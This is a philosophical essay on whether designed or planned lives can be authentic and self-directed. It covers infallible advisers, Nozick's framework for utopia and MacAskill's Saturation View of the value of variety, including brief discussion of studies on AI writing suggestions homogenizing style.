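Suppose a planner creates Vera to love keeping a lighthouse, and she does. If something is wrong with her love, it might be that somebody designed it at all, that the planner's purpose was selfish, or that she has no real chance of wanting anything else.

Design alone doesn't seem to stop a want from being a person's own. If a chance mutation had given Vera the same temperament, nobody would say that her love of the lighthouse was inauthentic. Even Bales, who opposes Petersen, doubts that he would be less autonomous if a creator god had designed him.

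Bales argues that makers impair a person's autonomy when they give her certain desires because those desires serve the makers' interests. They can avoid this by choosing her goals with her flourishing in mind and leaving her plenty of room to decide how to flourish. On this view, Vera's love is suspect if the planner gave it to her only to get somebody to mind the light.

But a bad motive does not always spoil the result. Suppose a couple have a son because they need help on their farm, and they hope he will love the work. He comes to love it after working in a city for a few years and finding that he misses the animals. His parents' reason for having him may hurt him, but it does not make his love of farming any less his own. A good motive may not help, either. Suppose a kind planner read that lighthouse keepers are the happiest people alive, and so made Vera unable to care about anything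 but keeping a lighthouse. She would have more reason than the farmers' son to wonder whether her life was her own.

Closing off a person's alternatives therefore seems to cause most of the damage to authenticity, although some closed alternatives cause none. A father who could never stop loving his daughter is not inauthentic. As Bales interprets Mele, a maker compels a person to have a desire by implanting it so deeply that she cannot in practice shed it. Humans may begin life with a few such desires, for food and warmth, but they develop many others that they can question and give up. Vera has only desires that she cannot shed. Petersen compares the launderer's love of laundry with hunger, and notes that Gandhi could reason himself out of eating. The comparison is weak because hunger leaves people free to pursue many other things, whereas a passion for laundry might fill the launderer's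 whole life. It is stronger if, as Petersen also suggests, she sometimes has enough of washing and turns to Shakespeare.

Vera also needs to know what the alternatives are. A person who could change in principle probably won't if she has never met anyone who lives differently. The designer's purpose also matters, because a designer who needs a lighthouse keeper has a motive to keep Vera from learning about other ways to live.

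### Installing a want or living with it

If structural views are right, a planner can make a mind authentic just by giving it the ability to consider its own wants and making it wholeheartedly approve of them. Sun Probe would then have been authentic within moments of waking, and so would every copy of it. Hedonium would not be authentic, because it cannot consider anything, but people who adore the life they are given would be.

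On historical views, authenticity takes more time and resources to produce. If Second Probe took twenty years to grow up, more than 2,400 Sun Probes could live and die one after another in the same time. Copying Second Probe as an adult would not avoid the delay, because the copy would remember a school it never attended and start out with values it had never had a chance to test. A planner could not copy that testing, but the copy could still make the values its own by living with them for long enough among people who valued other things.

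The planner would also lose control over the outcome, because some of the young probes would rather teach or write music than dive into the Sun. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept this loss as a consequence of creating beings who deserve freedom.

A planner with Diana's knowledge might not have to make that sacrifice. It could foresee how each possible person would turn out and create only those who, after a full and open upbringing, would choose what the plan needed. Schwitzgebel would object because he thinks nobody should guarantee in advance where a person's reflection will lead, and Bales would want to know whose interests the plan served. But unlike Vera, these people could examine other ways of life and take them seriously, and that difference seems to matter most. The planner would simply have known beforehand that they would not prefer those ways of life.

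## Can a planner arrange a society of self-directed people?

Some people who grow up among real alternatives will still choose badly, and a planner that can predict how lives turn out will often foresee it. The planner could say nothing, or it could give advice so good that nobody would have a reason to ignore it. If people lose nothing by following such advice, a planner could make every important decision for them without making their lives any worse.

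### An adviser who is always right

Suppose Nadia can't decide whether to train as a nurse or take over her aunt's bakery. She consults an adviser that knows her values and temperament, wants only what is best for her, and has never been wrong. It recommends the bakery, so she becomes a baker. Within a few years she also lets it choose where she lives, who she dates and how she spends her Sundays.

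In *Outsourcing Self-Government* (*Ethics*, 2010), Mikhail Valdman argues that people can hand decisions to a trustworthy expert without losing anything that matters in itself. Self-government is still useful in practice, because most people know their own tastes better than strangers do, and real advisers make mistakes or have something to sell. But these are reasons to be careful about whom to trust, and none of them applies to Nadia. People also already hand over parts of their lives, such as their tax returns, without feeling diminished.

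Many people would nevertheless refuse to hand over a marriage or a career, and some philosophers treat such refusals as evidence that autonomy has value of its own. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* considers a patient who has to decide whether to have a complicated operation. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that deciding for himself would not make him better off, because otherwise his refusal to delegate might show only that he cares about his wellbeing. After a lifetime of fallible advisers, people may find that assumption hard to take seriously. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence against Valdman, and his critics need to explain what Nadia has lost.

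### What Nadia may have lost

She may have stopped using an important ability. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people exercise judgment and moral preference only when they make choices, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He granted that someone might be guided along a good path without them, but asked what that person would be worth as a human being.

Valdman's defenders can reply that Nadia has plenty of other uses for her judgment, such as running her bakery. On Hurka's scoring, a goal counts when a person reaches it, whoever suggested it, so an adviser who pointed her towards a more ambitious business might raise her total. The argument from ability therefore shows only that Nadia should make some difficult choices, not necessarily these. Still, working out how to fit together a career, a family and friends may be the most demanding judgment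 that many people ever make, and they would not easily find a substitute for it.

Another possibility is that Nadia's life is no longer fully her own. Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* examines this through Thomas Hill's example of a wife devoted to serving her husband. If he wants her to invite certain guests, she treats his wish as a weighty reason to do so, and she would do the same if he wanted different guests. A robber's victim is in a similar position, because she has reason to do whatever the robber demands. Garnett concludes that the wife has put herself under another person's rule, even though nobody threatens her and her devotion may come from her deepest values.

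Someone who relies on an expert, by contrast, defers to the expert's judgment and not to what the expert wants. In Garnett's example, a doctor recommends one medicine, but the patient then finds an email revealing that the doctor has a grudge, hopes the medicine will do harm and thinks another would be best. A patient who still trusts the doctor's expertise should take the other medicine. Nadia likewise relies on her adviser's judgment about her own good, so she isn't under its rule in the way that the wife is under her husband's. Garnett leaves open whether relying on someone's judgment can reduce autonomy in other ways.

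Garnett also describes a young man who dreams of being an architect but takes over the family farm because his father tells him to. The son freely decides to obey, so he has more control over his life than if his father had held a gun to his head. But Garnett compares him to a novelist who chooses to build her book around someone else's plot and is therefore less fully its author than if she had invented the plot herself.

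This comparison seems to cover more than Garnett's theory does. Suppose an editor recommends a plot purely because it would suit the novelist's talents. A novelist who uses it has not submitted to the editor's will, but the plot is still the editor's. In this sense Nadia has given up some authorship of her life. Valdman could accept this and ask why it matters who invented the plot if the book is better. People who think authorship is good in itself will see a loss here, but the comparison probably won't persuade anyone else.

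Wall's *Autonomy and Options* gives them a more direct reason. He imagines someone with almost no options who happens to have the life she would have chosen, but has no control over it. He also imagines someone who weighs several options and picks the best, then learns that it was the only one available. She got what she wanted, yet she may feel that her choice lacked something. Nadia is better off than either of them because she can dismiss her adviser. But Wall thinks of autonomy as a continuing way of living, which a single free decision at the start can't secure. Nadia is still running her life if she considers the adviser's reasons and sometimes overrules it, but not if she has stopped asking for those reasons.

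Finally, there may have been no fact about which life was better for Nadia before she committed herself to one. Wall takes from Nozick the idea of "creative pluralism", on which no single correct ranking settles how to trade off different goods. Nursing and baking might each be good for Nadia in ways that no common scale can compare. Once she commits herself to the bakery, she will have apprentices to train and customers who depend on her, which will give her reasons to stay that she didn't have before.

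The adviser could still predict which option Nadia would pick if left alone, and recommend that one. She would then acquire the same customers and the same reasons. But on Nozick's view, people express their individuality in the choices they make when neither option ranks above the other, and a predicted choice is not one that she has made. This is the most persuasive reply to Valdman because it doesn't require anyone to prefer a worse life because they chose it. When two lives are both excellent, Nadia gives up nothing by deciding for herself. The reply doesn't help her when one option is clearly worse, so if the bakery were about to go bankrupt, she would be better off taking the adviser's recommendation.

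### Experiments in living

Wilhelm von Humboldt and Mill asked what kind of society lets people develop. Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman, wrote *The Limits of State Action* in the early 1790s. He thought people should aim for the fullest and most harmonious development of their powers, which required both freedom and a variety of situations. Even a free person, he believed, would develop poorly in monotonous surroundings. He feared that a government that looked after its citizens' welfare too closely would make them alike and sap their energy.

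Mill adopted the phrase "variety of situations" and added an argument about knowledge. He thought that while human beings are imperfect, different experiments in living are useful for the same reason that different opinions are. People find out what a way of life is worth when somebody tries it. If a few families raise their children together, their neighbours can see how it goes before deciding whether to copy them.

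Mill also claimed, in a passage that Wall quotes, that a person's own way of arranging their life is the best one because it is their own, whatever its merits. On this view, choosing is part of what makes a life good, whether or not anyone learns from it.

A planner that already knows which life would suit each person doesn't need further experiments, and it can accommodate the differences between people without leaving them free. Mill observed that a man can get a coat to fit only if it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is harder to fit than a coat. He was arguing that people should have many ways of living to choose from. But a planner with perfect knowledge of each person could tailor a life to each of them, and no two lives would have to be alike. It could even put people through varied situations, as a school does with its timetable, to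 develop the powers that Humboldt cared about.

Only the claim that choosing is part of the good gives such a planner a reason to let people decide. That reason may not always be enough. If someone is about to choose a life of misery, a planner could reasonably think that the value of choosing does not outweigh the misery. The argument from discovery also still applies while the planner is learning, because somebody has to try an unfamiliar way of life first unless the planner can deduce from theory how people would fare in it.

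### When everyone asks the same adviser

It also applies to present-day AI systems, which advise very many people without knowing how each of them should live. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) discusses nudging, which means steering people's choices without forcing them. Large-scale nudging by AI could offer "autocomplete for life", but the paper warns, as Mill might have, that it could suppress the scattered trial and error through which people find out what is true.

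The best evidence so far comes from a study of writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about topics such as their favourite food and holiday. Some had an AI tool that suggested how to continue each sentence. The tool tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. Indian participants kept 25% of its suggestions and Americans kept 19%. The two groups' writing became more alike, mainly because the Indians wrote more like the Americans.

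Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on fiction. Nearly 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative on average, but stories by writers who received one AI idea were about 11% more similar to one another than stories by writers who received none. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites other research in which AI made writers' vocabulary and meaning less varied, or steered them towards opinions that the model's output favoured.

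These experiments are only distantly related to Nadia's decision. A person who accepts a suggested sentence about pizza in a short task may still cook dal at home. Nobody has measured whether people who consult the same AI for ten years end up in more similar careers or marriages. Much of the other research is even less relevant because it compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by humans, as *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out.

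The effect might also depend on how people get their advice. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that one general assistant may lead many writers to the same ideas, while several specialised ones may offer them a wider range. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) suggests that advice from AI may increase diversity in some settings by showing people options they would otherwise have missed. For example, a teenager in a town where every boy becomes a miner might learn from a chatbot how to apply to music college.

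Similarity is a poor measure of self-direction. When doctors showed that smoking caused cancer, millions of people quit and became more alike in that respect, but they were no less in charge of their lives. A planner could also produce a varied society by assigning everyone a way of life at random, and nobody would have chosen their own. These studies can show that a shared adviser narrows the range of things people try, which is a loss as long as people have something to learn from one another.

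### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and the Buddha, and says that obviously no one kind of society could be best for all of them. He proposes a framework in which people can found whatever communities they like, join any that will have them, and leave. A community could be a strict religious commune or a workers' cooperative, and its rules could be far less liberal than the framework's, as long as nobody had to stay. The framework needs only a minimal state to protect people from force, theft and fraud. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader calls the minimal state in this role a "meta-utopia".

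Nozick distinguished two ways of finding good communities. People using a design device work out what the best society would be like and then build it, while those using a filter device start with many candidates and eliminate the ones that fail some test. His framework relies mainly on a filter. People try different communities and leave the ones they dislike, and a community that too few people want either changes or disappears. Design still has a role, because somebody has to think up each community before anyone can try it.

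Filters suit designers who can recognise a bad result but can't describe the ideal one in advance. Nozick remarked that evolution would be a sensible method for a modest deity who didn't know exactly what sort of creature it wanted to make. So this part of his case, like Mill's argument for experiments, depends on ignorance. Suppose Nadia would leave a farming commune after a year, spend another year in a monastery, and then settle happily in a port. A planner who knew this could save her two years by sending her straight to the port, but she would then be like Wall's person who has the life she would have chosen without having chosen it.

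The right to leave also protects people, however much the planner knows. If the port becomes a bad place to live or Nadia changes, she can go. If a planner instead promised to move her whenever moving would be good for her, she would have to rely on its goodwill.

A planner could still make the right to leave worthless. Nozick introduces the framework through a thought experiment in which people imagine worlds to live in, and the inhabitants of those worlds can imagine better ones and leave. He forbids anyone to specify that the inhabitants want most of all to stay, because their freedom to leave would then be no test of the world. He notes that people in the real world can't create their companions to order, but a planner who created people could fill each community with people like Vera, whom it had designed to love keeping a lighthouse. They would be free to leave but never would, so the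 filter wouldn't remove any community, however bad it was.

### Supplying the conditions

A planner who avoided this trick could do a lot to help the framework succeed. Nozick acknowledged that moving is expensive, that people may not know what other communities are like, and that some communities may try to keep their members ignorant. He also thought children have to learn about the alternatives somehow. A rich planner could pay for the moves, publish honest accounts of each community and run the schools. These measures can all be copied from one place to another.

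Deciding which options to provide would be harder. Wall gives two reasons to doubt that more options are always better. People sometimes direct their lives by closing off options, as they do when they marry, so a planner who kept every option open would prevent them from making commitments. Some options also tempt people away from their own plans. Wall's extreme example is the song of the sirens, which no sailor could resist. An option also has to appeal to the person who has it, so a thousand excellent careers in music are little use to somebody who is tone-deaf and wants to farm. Wall also argues that some people may need access to immoral options, which a planner trying to maximise value would be tempted to remove.

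Even if the planner gets the options right, it supplies only the conditions for self-direction, because people still have to make the choices. One could call this mass production in a looser sense, since a farmer doesn't make wheat grow either, yet reliably produces it by the tonne. A planner who leaves people to direct their own lives can likewise expect most of them to do so. But the farmer chooses the crop, while the planner has to let people decide what their lives will contain.

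Some self-directed people will choose to let someone else decide for them. The planner could ban advisers like Nadia's, but that would overrule a decision she had made. Garnett describes a similar problem for a person who wants to obey someone else. If she obeys, she isn't directing her own life, and if the planner stops her, she isn't living as she wants to. He also argues that adults harm children by deliberately teaching them to defer to other people's wishes, because someone with that disposition can't fully lead a life of their own. A planner could have its schools teach children to make their own choices, and accept that a few would still grow up wanting to obey someone else.

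## Is a world of identical excellent lives worse than a varied one?

Even people who direct their own lives could all end up living the same way. If that way were the best one, a planner might see no reason to want any other. William MacAskill tests this idea by comparing two worlds in an April 2026 Forethought draft, which came out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives but differ widely in personality, interests, talents and accomplishments. The best of these lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same character and history.

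MacAskill thinks Variety is better. He also thinks that almost every standard theory about the value of populations has to disagree.

### From two principles to a monoculture

His argument uses two principles that hold under most of these theories. The Pareto principle is that a world is better than another with the same people if someone in it is better off and nobody is worse off. The Anonymity principle is that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, whoever those people are and however they live.

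Suppose Variety contains only three people: a sailor with a wellbeing of 98, a botanist with 99 and a composer with 100. Raising the sailor and the botanist to 100, while they remain a sailor and a botanist, improves the world by Pareto. A world with three copies of the composer also has three people at 100, so it is as good as the improved world by Anonymity. The world of three composers is therefore better than the original one.

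The argument applies to more than the total view, because it does not depend on adding up wellbeing. Theories that use average wellbeing also rank the three composers higher, as do theories that count only wellbeing above a threshold. Forethought's shorter summary points out that even egalitarians should prefer them, because copies are perfectly equal. Such theories could allow some variety if two different lives produced exactly the same wellbeing from the same resources, but they would not count it as a loss if the planner dropped one of them.

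### Four reasons to value variety

Someone may prefer Variety only because variety is useful. People learn from one another's experiments in living, and anyone unsure which lives are best has reason to hedge by supporting several kinds. MacAskill accepts both points but gives four reasons to think variety is also good in itself.

MacAskill imagines a wonderful moment, perhaps of falling in love or of creative insight, that is better than any people have experienced. Another moment would be very slightly better and take no more resources to produce, so a planner fills the world with that one, and the first moment never happens. MacAskill feels that this would be a tremendous loss. He connects this feeling with an idea in Plato and Leibniz that a perfectly good God would create many kinds of worthwhile life, not only the best kind.

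He then considers variety within a single life. He thinks that most people, if they could live extremely long lives, would choose a wide range of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Some utilitarians judge a world by imagining living every life in it. Someone who did that would presumably want the lives to vary too.

Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's announcement of the view, doubts that anyone can imagine repetition without boredom, because nobody has experienced it. If the wellbeing of people in Homogeneity already takes account of any boredom, then marking the world down for its sameness counts that boredom twice. Erasing people's memories before each repetition might remove the boredom, and many people would probably still refuse to relive one perfect afternoon forever. But they could have reasons other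 than the sameness, since nobody could finish a difficult piece of work or keep up a friendship in an afternoon that always started again.

MacAskill's third reason is that bringing something into existence for the first time has special value. His examples include the first journey to the South Pole and Michelangelo's *David*, which seems to have had more value than any of its replicas. Theories of achievement can explain part of the South Pole example without valuing novelty, since the first explorers faced a harder task. If a later explorer faced the same difficulties and dealt with them equally well, neither Hurka nor Bradford would have a clear reason to think less of her achievement. MacAskill could agree and still hold that her journey adds less to the world, because his claim is about the world's value, not how much credit she deserves.

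Novelty alone seems worthless. A commenter called JKM imagines a polar bear crossing the ice by a route no bear has taken before, and sees no value in its being the first. MacAskill can accept this, as long as he values novelty only in new forms of things that are already good.

His last reason is that valuing variety helps with other puzzles about populations. The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: however many excellent lives a world contains, a world with enough lives barely worth living would be better. It also seems to favour a tiny chance of an enormous benefit over a very large one that is certain. Whether valuing variety avoids these results depends on how one measures variety.

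### The Saturation View

MacAskill calls his proposal the Saturation View. He pictures all possible kinds of experience arranged on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. A good experience lights up its own place on the wheel and the places nearby, and a better one gives more light. Each further experience in the same area adds less brightness than the one before, and no place can exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness of its wheel, minus the total for suffering, which MacAskill measures separately in the same way.

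He illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells represent kinds of experience that can be very good or very bad, and the central cell represents experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An experience in an outer cell divides its wellbeing equally between that cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. A cell with x units of wellbeing has a brightness of x/(x+1). One unit gives a brightness of 1/2, three units give 3/4, and no finite amount gives 1.

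Suppose a planner can produce 48 units of wellbeing and puts them all into the middle cell of one side. The units are shared equally between that cell and the five it touches, so six cells get 8 units each and have a brightness of 8/9. The world is worth 6 × 8/9, or about 5.33. If the planner instead puts 6 units into each of the eight outer cells, every cell in the grid gets some wellbeing. Each corner, for example, keeps 1.5 of its own units and gets 1 from each of the two side cells next to it.

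| Cells | Number of cells | Units in each | Brightness of each | Total brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 3.5 | 0.78 | 3.11 |
| Middles of the sides | 4 | 6 | 0.86 | 3.43 |
| Centre | 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Whole grid | 9 | 48 in all | | 7.45 |

The two worlds contain the same amount of wellbeing, but the varied one is worth about 40% more. Adding copies to the monoculture cannot make up the difference, because no monoculture can reach a value of 6, while a varied world can approach 9. Doubling the monoculture to 96 units raises its value only from 5.33 to 5.65. Just 16 units spread evenly over the outer cells are worth 5.59, more than 48 units of a single kind.

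The small grid makes copying look worse than MacAskill thinks it is. He expects a realistic map to need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and brightness to increase almost in proportion to wellbeing until there are a vast number of near-copies. A second copy of a blissful life would then be almost as valuable as the first.

In this respect his proposal differs from the theory that two identical experiences are one experience. On that theory, a perfect copy adds nothing, but a copy with one background object in a different colour adds as much as any other life. A planner could therefore fill the universe with lives that differed only in their wallpaper, and each would count in full. On the Saturation View, lives with trivial differences add no more than exact copies do.

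The grid also shows how the view deals with the other puzzles. Barely good experiences light only the central cell, so no number of them can be worth more than 1, and the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. Because no world can be worth more than 9, gambling on a better world or nothing can be better than having a world worth 7.45 for certain only if the chance of success is at least 83%.

MacAskill has not settled whether the map should show whole lives or smaller units, such as single experiences and achievements, though he prefers the smaller units. If it showed whole lives, the view could imply that it is better to help someone with a very unusual life than someone worse off with an ordinary life.

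But using smaller units makes some repetition acceptable again. One woman could have all eight kinds of excellent experience on the nine-cell grid, and a world containing only copies of her could come as close to 9 as any other world. A realistic map would be too large for one life to cover, but even then, copies of a rich and varied life would do better than copies of a single ecstatic moment.

### The Identicals

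MacAskill thinks that sameness makes a world worse. In *Individuality as Difference*, Kahane (2024) argues that it is bad for the people who are the same. He imagines many people with identical personalities, pasts and thoughts, whom he calls the Identicals. They started out alike in identical surroundings and have stayed alike, though nobody cloned them or forces them to conform.

The Identicals can be free and autonomous, since each makes her own informed choices, even though everyone else makes the same ones. They can also be authentic, because they don't imitate anyone. An Identical who tried to stand out might even be going against her nature. They can be happy, understand the world and achieve impressive things.

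Friendship is harder to include, so Kahane allows for two kinds of Identical who live in pairs, with every pair doing the same things. He finds this "ever so slightly" less horrifying. Theories of wellbeing imply that the Identicals have marvellous lives, but he concludes that these theories overlook the good of people being different from one another.

To matter, the differences have to relate to something already valuable. Giving each Identical a distinctive sense of humour might help, but unique fingerprints would not. Kahane suggests that extreme similarity is positively bad for a person, and that once she is distinct enough, standing out further matters less. He thinks she may even have reason to choose a unique achievement over a somewhat greater one that many others share.

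Kahane does not think the problem is that the Identicals are replaceable. If somebody secretly swapped one of them for another, a man who loved her would still lose her, as Tom would lose Ruth. But Kahane thinks the man's love would carry less weight, because he could not have chosen her for anything that set her apart. He could only have picked her, as a shopper picks one of many identical tins. It is doubtful that the weight of love generally depends on such a choice, since parents do not choose their children for their distinctive qualities either.

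Kahane and MacAskill would also judge some changes differently. If one Identical among thousands became strikingly different, the world would hardly be more varied, but Kahane thinks the change would be momentous for her. If a planner instead filled a distant galaxy with varied people whom the Identicals would never meet, the world would be much better on MacAskill's view. Kahane leaves open whom a person needs to differ from, so his view doesn't settle whether the Identicals' own lives would improve.

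Both answers have awkward consequences. If everyone in the universe counts, a planner could harm a woman on Earth by making copies of her in another galaxy, without changing anything she notices. If only the people around her count, the planner can make as many copies as it likes, as long as it keeps them apart.

Kahane's view offers a way to reject the argument for a monoculture. If being different is part of wellbeing, three copies of the composer would each be worse off than the one composer was, so the planner could not assume that they would all have a wellbeing of 100. Someone who agrees with Kahane can therefore keep both Pareto and Anonymity and still prefer Variety.

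### Running the universe twice

In *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, Schwitzgebel (2023) asks how much value an exact repeat of a whole universe would add. It might add nothing, as much as the original, or something in between. It could even lower the total value, if there is something precious about events that happen only once.

Schwitzgebel uses the example of a goldfish to argue that a good universe is worth repeating. The goldfish swims around a ring-shaped pool, taking two minutes to complete a lap and forgetting everything after thirty seconds. On each lap it has exactly the same pleasant experiences and greets the same fish as a stranger. If somebody stopped the goldfish and explained the situation, it would still want to see what was around the next bend. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right to want this, however many laps it had already swum.

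He accepts that later runs may be worth less than the first, but doesn't think their value has to shrink towards zero. If the first run were worth 1 and every later run were worth 1/2, endless repetition would have infinite value. On the Saturation View, by contrast, the total value of repetition approaches a ceiling.

The goldfish example does not settle this disagreement. The goldfish's choice is between another lap and nothing, and MacAskill agrees that a copy of something good is better than nothing. But a planner with limited resources has to choose between another copy and something different. Stopping a fish that wants to go on also differs from declining to create a second fish, since only the first frustrates anyone.

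In a chapter on the same subject, Schwitzgebel notes that the universe may well be infinite and contain infinitely many near-duplicates of everyone, and he recommends celebrating this possibility. It would be much less welcome on the simplest form of the Saturation View. If every kind of good experience already occurred infinitely often, each kind would already contribute as much value as it could, and nobody could make the world better by adding more of them.

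MacAskill's preferred solution is to measure wellbeing with a number system that includes infinitely small quantities. Helping someone would then still improve such a world, but by less than any ordinary positive number. This ranks the options correctly but hardly captures how much it matters to relieve a famine.

### Who gains from variety?

In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, Elliott Thornley said Homogeneity seemed obviously better to him. Changing Homogeneity into Variety makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. A planner could tell the sailor, whose wellbeing is 98 when it could have been 100, that the universe is now more varied, but this benefits neither her nor anyone else. Thornley cites Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

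In a follow-up on his Substack, MacAskill replies that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not claiming that each person benefits. Anyone who thinks that art or the natural environment has value apart from its benefits to people has to say something similar. They would sometimes prefer a world in which a forest survives, even if somebody is slightly worse off and nobody is better off.

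He also compares the sailor to one moment in a varied life. A woman who spends Tuesday sailing instead of repeating her best day has a less than perfect Tuesday, but it would be odd for her to complain on Tuesday's behalf. This comparison is weaker, because the same woman lives the whole varied life, while nobody lives through all the lives in Variety.

MacAskill suggests, in what he calls a poetic phrasing, that morally speaking we may all be living one life. People who reject this may feel that he is repeating Connie's mistake from Chappell's example, except that the brightness of a map replaces total wellbeing.

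Thornley's complaint on behalf of a harmed person also assumes that the same people exist in both worlds. A planner deciding whom to create would normally choose between different people. The sailor, like Petersen's launderer, could not then complain that the planner should have given her a different life. Thornley could still say that nobody benefits from the variety. Kahane would disagree, since he thinks being different benefits the sailor herself.

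Another critic worried about equality. Suppose a billion people live similar, moderately good lives, and a planner has some resources to spare. On the Saturation View, it might be best to give them all to one person, because there are plenty of moderately good lives but no tycoons. MacAskill answers that extra wellbeing alone does not make a life a different kind of life, so the tycoon would have to live differently in other ways. He accepts that the gain in variety could then outweigh the inequality.

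A world could also become too uniform without a planner. If everyone looked for the best possible life, they might all settle on the same one, each for good reasons. MacAskill suggests that people who valued variety could agree to live in different ways, much as people agree to pay for a park that nobody would pay for alone. But if the sailor really wanted to compose, she would lose some authenticity as well as 2 units of wellbeing, because she would be living out someone else's idea of how she should contribute to that variety.

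### When suffering repeats

If variety matters because near-copies of a good experience add less and less value, near-copies of a bad one may also subtract less and less. On the nine-cell grid, 48 units of suffering in the middle cell of one side make the world worse by 5.33, but another 48 units of the same kind make it worse by only 0.31. A tenth batch makes it worse by about 0.0081, while a single barely good experience of 0.009 units makes it better by about 0.0089. The planner should therefore accept the tenth batch of torture in exchange for the barely good experience.

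MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and he considers the difficulty of dealing with very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. Tobias Häberli, another commenter on Forethought's announcement, points out that torture is just as bad for its victim even if other people have already suffered in the same way. He adds that, on MacAskill's view, the importance of helping the victim would depend on facts that nobody can check, such as whether distant aliens have had similar experiences.

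MacAskill anticipated these worries in the draft. He argued that each experience would affect only a tiny part of a realistic map, so ancient Egyptians and aliens would usually be irrelevant. Extra suffering would count for little only if there were astronomical numbers of near-copies, and he thinks people's intuitions may be unreliable at that scale. Häberli replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also involves enormous numbers, yet MacAskill counts it against the total view. This reply seems fair, and a planner with billions of galaxies would be more likely than anyone alive today to face such numbers.

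One alternative is to put a ceiling on the value of happiness and let suffering add up without limit. Then a tiny chance of enough extra suffering would outweigh the near-certainty of a utopia, so the extreme gambles MacAskill wanted to avoid would return. He argues that any theory faces a version of the cheap suffering problem if it limits how bad a world can be and weighs outcomes by their probability.

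In his example, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the universe is empty and a 50% chance that it is already full of suffering. She can do nothing, or take an option that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is full. If extra suffering hardly counts in a universe that is bad enough already, she should take the option.

Commenters also disagreed with MacAskill about whether varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. He has a weak intuition that they are, but says his view could treat all suffering as a single kind, so that its variety made no difference. That would satisfy people who think varied torture is no worse, but suffering of a single kind would still count for less as it accumulated, so later victims' suffering would count for less than earlier victims'.

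### Who draws the map?

MacAskill says that, for now, the map's distances and areas are just "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want" (an axiology is a theory of which worlds are better than others). Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that if a theorist draws the map to fit his own intuitions, it will deliver the results he wants.

The Saturation View avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if barely good experiences can cover no more than a small part of the range of possible experiences. Lammens finds it just as plausible that barely good lives could be more varied than excellent ones.

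MacAskill defends the assumption with two arguments. The first is that the map should record only variety worth having, and that people's dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence about which variety that is. The second is that some experiences, such as creative insight, cannot be barely good, whereas few kinds of experience seem to be only ever barely good. The second argument is stronger because it does not rely on the judgment that the map is supposed to support, but it applies only to single experiences. A whole life can combine creative insight with terrible pain and be barely worth living, and MacAskill accepts that enough such lives could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

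Philosophers often adjust their theories to fit considered judgments, so there is nothing improper about the method. But von Kriegstein's complaint about perfectionists applies here too. If people keep adjusting a theory until it fits, the fit is not independent evidence for it. MacAskill can reply that diminishing value for near-copies helps with several puzzles at once. This is an advantage, though the idea needs the extra assumption about barely good experiences to help with the Repugnant Conclusion.

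Cosmos Institute also thinks MacAskill has misunderstood why variety matters. It argues that people work out what is valuable by living in different ways, so no theorist can know in advance what future people will find worthwhile. This is a good reason for a planner not to commit now to a fixed view of what is valuable. It is less helpful for deciding whether Variety is better than Homogeneity, because MacAskill has already specified how good every life in the two worlds is.

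### Copying a whole village

Perhaps Homogeneity seems worse because its people would be less well off than MacAskill assumes. Suppose the composer has the best life in Variety partly because she has a husband, a rival she admires, and listeners who argue about her music. If a planner copies only her, none of these people exist. A reader of Forethought's newsletter noticed this problem. Either the copies are wrong about almost everyone in their lives, like users of Nozick's experience machine, or they know they live among duplicates and probably have a much duller time. Either way, they lack some of what made the composer's life good, unless only feelings count.

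A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up concludes that if wellbeing depends partly on relationships between people who are different, a planner who wants as much wellbeing as possible should copy whole communities instead of single minds. The planner might even copy an improved Earth repeatedly. The commenter does not find this obviously worse than a more varied universe.

Copying whole communities would still be mass-producing lives, in larger units, but it would preserve much of what copying a single person destroys. Each copy of a composer would have a husband and a rival, who really did know her and disagree with her. Each copy of the Earth would have its own South Pole, and the first people to reach it would be somewhere no one had been before.

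The right size for the copied unit depends on which goods it has to contain. Two people are enough for a friendship, but a composer needs an audience. Children need to grow up among people who live in different ways if they are to make their values their own, so a small village may not be enough. Kahane's pairs of Identicals are only limited evidence that adding relationships barely helps, because they are surrounded by thousands of others going through the same motions, whereas people on separate copies of the Earth might never know that they had duplicates.

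On the Saturation View, copying a community can work very well up to a point. The varied world in the table could consist of six copies of a village with eight inhabitants, each with 1 unit of wellbeing in a different outer cell. It would be worth the same 7.45 as a world of 48 people with separate histories if their experiences fell into the same cells in the same amounts. On a finer map, the copied villages would eventually be worth less than the world of separate histories, because their inhabitants would repeat only the same few kinds of experience.

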